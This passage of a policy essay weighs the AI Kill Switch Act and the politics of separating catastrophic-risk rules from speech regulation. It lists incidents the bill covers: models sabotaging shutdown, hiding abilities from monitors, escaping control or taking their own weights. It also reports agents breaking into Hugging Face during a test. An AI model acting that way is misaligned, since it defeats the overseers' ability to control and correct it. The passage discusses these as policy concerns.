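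Two months earlier Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. The change is encouraging for people worried about catastrophic risk, since rules that bind both countries would answer the objection about China. But it is very vague, because neither government has said that the guardrails include tests of frontier models, and a president can agree with Xi on human control without requiring anything of OpenAI.

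From May to November, the public argument over testing was about who should hold power over the companies and whether Congress should put that power into law. The administration evidently accepts that some models are dangerous enough to stop, at least because of what they can do to computer networks. But it resists a law specifying when it should act.

### The Moran–Lieu bill

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the kind of ally that separation is supposed to win. He and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The printed text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, so the disclosure probably did more to publicize the bill than to inspire it.

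The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Their operators must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Those companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside of structured testing:

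- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down;
- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or by getting hold of its own weights.

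After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending some users to a full shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The casualty threshold is much lower than California's, and three of the four kinds of incident require no victims. But the secretary could not issue an order until an incident had happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions credible risk only in the part on what companies must be able to do, so its wording doesn't fully support Carson's description.

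The bill would also have done little about the attack that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach of Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped, but the revenue rule would be a harder obstacle. If the $500 million has to come from the particular model, the law would not cover a new model, the kind people know least about, until the year after it had earned that much. Homeland Security could correct this, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions by regulation every year.

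Moran defended the bill in language that suits a Texas conservative. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said, adding that "stewardship" meant keeping the ability to control what we build. Many Christians use that word for the duty to look after what God has entrusted to them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that companies able to shut down their agents would sell more of them. Both men were answering the fear that safety rules would slow America down, and they apparently didn't think a Republican audience needed much reassurance about censorship.

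The bill would have the secretary act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Senate Republicans had accused of becoming a censor. That seems a poor choice for a sponsor trying to keep catastrophic risk apart from the fight over speech. The FRONTIER Act uses the Commerce Department instead, and Hawley's bill uses the Department of Energy. Moran signed on anyway. Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a bill he introduced himself, under which developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and accidents to the Commerce Department.

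In late November the shutdown bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters, including most Republicans, supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI down. Few people would tell a pollster they oppose such a requirement, so the figure probably overstates how many would defend the bill against the president.

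### Populists who want content rules

Many of the conservatives most willing to regulate AI, including Hawley, Blackburn and Ron DeSantis, also want to regulate its output. If separation meant asking them to give up speech policy, it would drive away the allies it is meant to attract.

Supporters of separation usually reply that each bill should keep the two issues apart, but a politician can support both kinds of bill. Hawley, for example, can vote for the GUARD Act and for a separate bill on federal testing. This works when drafting bills, but it is harder to keep the issues apart when arguing for them. Under strict separation, Doug Fiefia would have had to argue for his Utah bill by talking about bioweapons instead of a teenager's suicide, and he would have lost his most persuasive example.

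A looser version of the strategy would rely on Vance's distinction between protecting children and policing opinions, which most conservatives seem to accept. Advocates could keep rules about opinions, bias and misinformation out of their bills but still include protections for children. Some civil libertarians would object to the child-safety provisions, because a rule against upsetting teenagers can lead a cautious company to censor adults too, but a sponsor could put those provisions in a separate bill.

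A bill that leaves out speech also offers nothing to conservatives who fear that AI companies will suppress their views, such as DeSantis and the writers at NewsBusters. They would see no harm in a bill on bioweapons but have little interest in it. Sponsors could offer them a clause that forbids officials from using the law against anyone's viewpoint, like the one in Blackburn's current text of the Kids Online Safety Act. Such a clause restrains the government without telling a company what its model may say, so it would hardly count as the speech policy that separation is meant to avoid.

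### Blocking a bill and passing one

The moratorium's opponents only had to agree on opposing it. Supporters of a federal safety law would have to agree on its text, and the law would need 60 votes in the Senate, congressional leaders willing to schedule a vote, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Conservatives who opposed the moratorium have not committed to supporting such a law.

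The bill's progress in September depended heavily on party leaders. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no proposal ready for a vote. Several senators said that AI regulation did not come up in any depth at their party's lunch on 15 September, one day after the president called the danger a hoax. The bill could not have advanced without Johnson's support, even if every Republican had privately agreed with Moran.

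Supporters of the strategy can answer that some of the same people have now agreed on a bill. Steinhauser and Carson opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft because of its effect on state laws, but both endorsed the shutdown bill, which doesn't override state safety rules. They disagree about many other subjects, so their agreement suggests that a narrow bill can hold together a coalition from the right and the left. However, the drafters had to deal with preemption as well as speech, and endorsements are much easier to get than votes.

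Another reply is that a crisis could change votes in Congress. Solender notes that after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the Capitol riot, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. New efforts did appear within a week of Coxon's resignation. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and a Democratic colleague started a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to begin work on a federal framework. But the House then left for a six-week recess without voting on anything. If a break-in by rogue agents and a public warning of extinction produced only letters and a caucus, Congress may not act until something much worse happens, which advocates are trying to prevent.

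When Democrats take the majority in January, they will control the schedule, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to prevent a vote on a bill by ignoring it. Supporters will still need Republican votes. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist whom Politico interviewed in October, thought that politicians who seized on the issue would probably reach voters beyond their own base. That gives ambitious senators a reason to join, but most of the Republicans needed to override a veto come from states where Trump's opinion matters more than independent voters' opinions.

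### Whether officials could use a safety power against speech

Even if a bill has no rules about speech, conservatives should worry most that an official who can stop a model for safety reasons can also threaten to stop it for other reasons. The shutdown bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim", according to the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it "dangerously unclear" who would use such powers and when.

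"On a whim" is unfair, because the bill requires an incident, consultation and a proportionate response. But the critics have a real case based on the bill's wording. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of violating the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary could order such suspensions after an incident, and many companies' terms of service forbid hateful or misleading content.

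Suppose that in 2029 a Democratic secretary learns that a popular model has hidden one of its actions from the software monitoring it. This counts as a covered incident even though nobody has been hurt. The secretary orders the company to suspend accounts that are mass-producing posts about election fraud, on the ground that they probably break the company's own rule against misinformation. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The request does not suspend the order. The company may go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the election could be over before the judges rule.

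The company would have a strong case in court. Suspending political accounts has nothing to do with a model that evades monitoring, so the order would be disproportionate and would probably violate the First Amendment. The sponsors could also make the abuse much harder by deleting the reference to terms of service, which the shutdown power doesn't depend on.

Informal pressure, which House Judiciary Republicans accused Biden's officials of using on social media companies, is harder to prevent. A company that knows the government can shut down its main product may change its model's answers after one phone call, and no court would hear about it. This could happen under a Republican president too. Companies that sell to the government already have to consider Trump's views on "woke AI", and some conservatives might welcome that pressure while a Republican is president.

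Lieu's best answer is that the government can already do this. He points to the June directive against Anthropic and argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". On this view, a conservative who fears arbitrary power should prefer a statute with defined incidents, a report to Congress and an appeal. The argument would be stronger if the statute replaced the older powers. But nothing in the bill stops Commerce from using export law again, so a secretary who found the new procedure inconvenient could ask a colleague to use the old one.

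The danger also depends on what power officials have. SB 53 and Hawley's bill give officials less leverage, because neither lets them block a model's release over its test results. The approval system Humans First wants would give them the most, because a company would need their consent for every new model and a delay alone could cost it billions. Conservatives who worry about both catastrophic risk and censorship therefore have a reason to prefer testing and reporting to licensing, although testing and reporting alone would not keep a dangerous model off the market.
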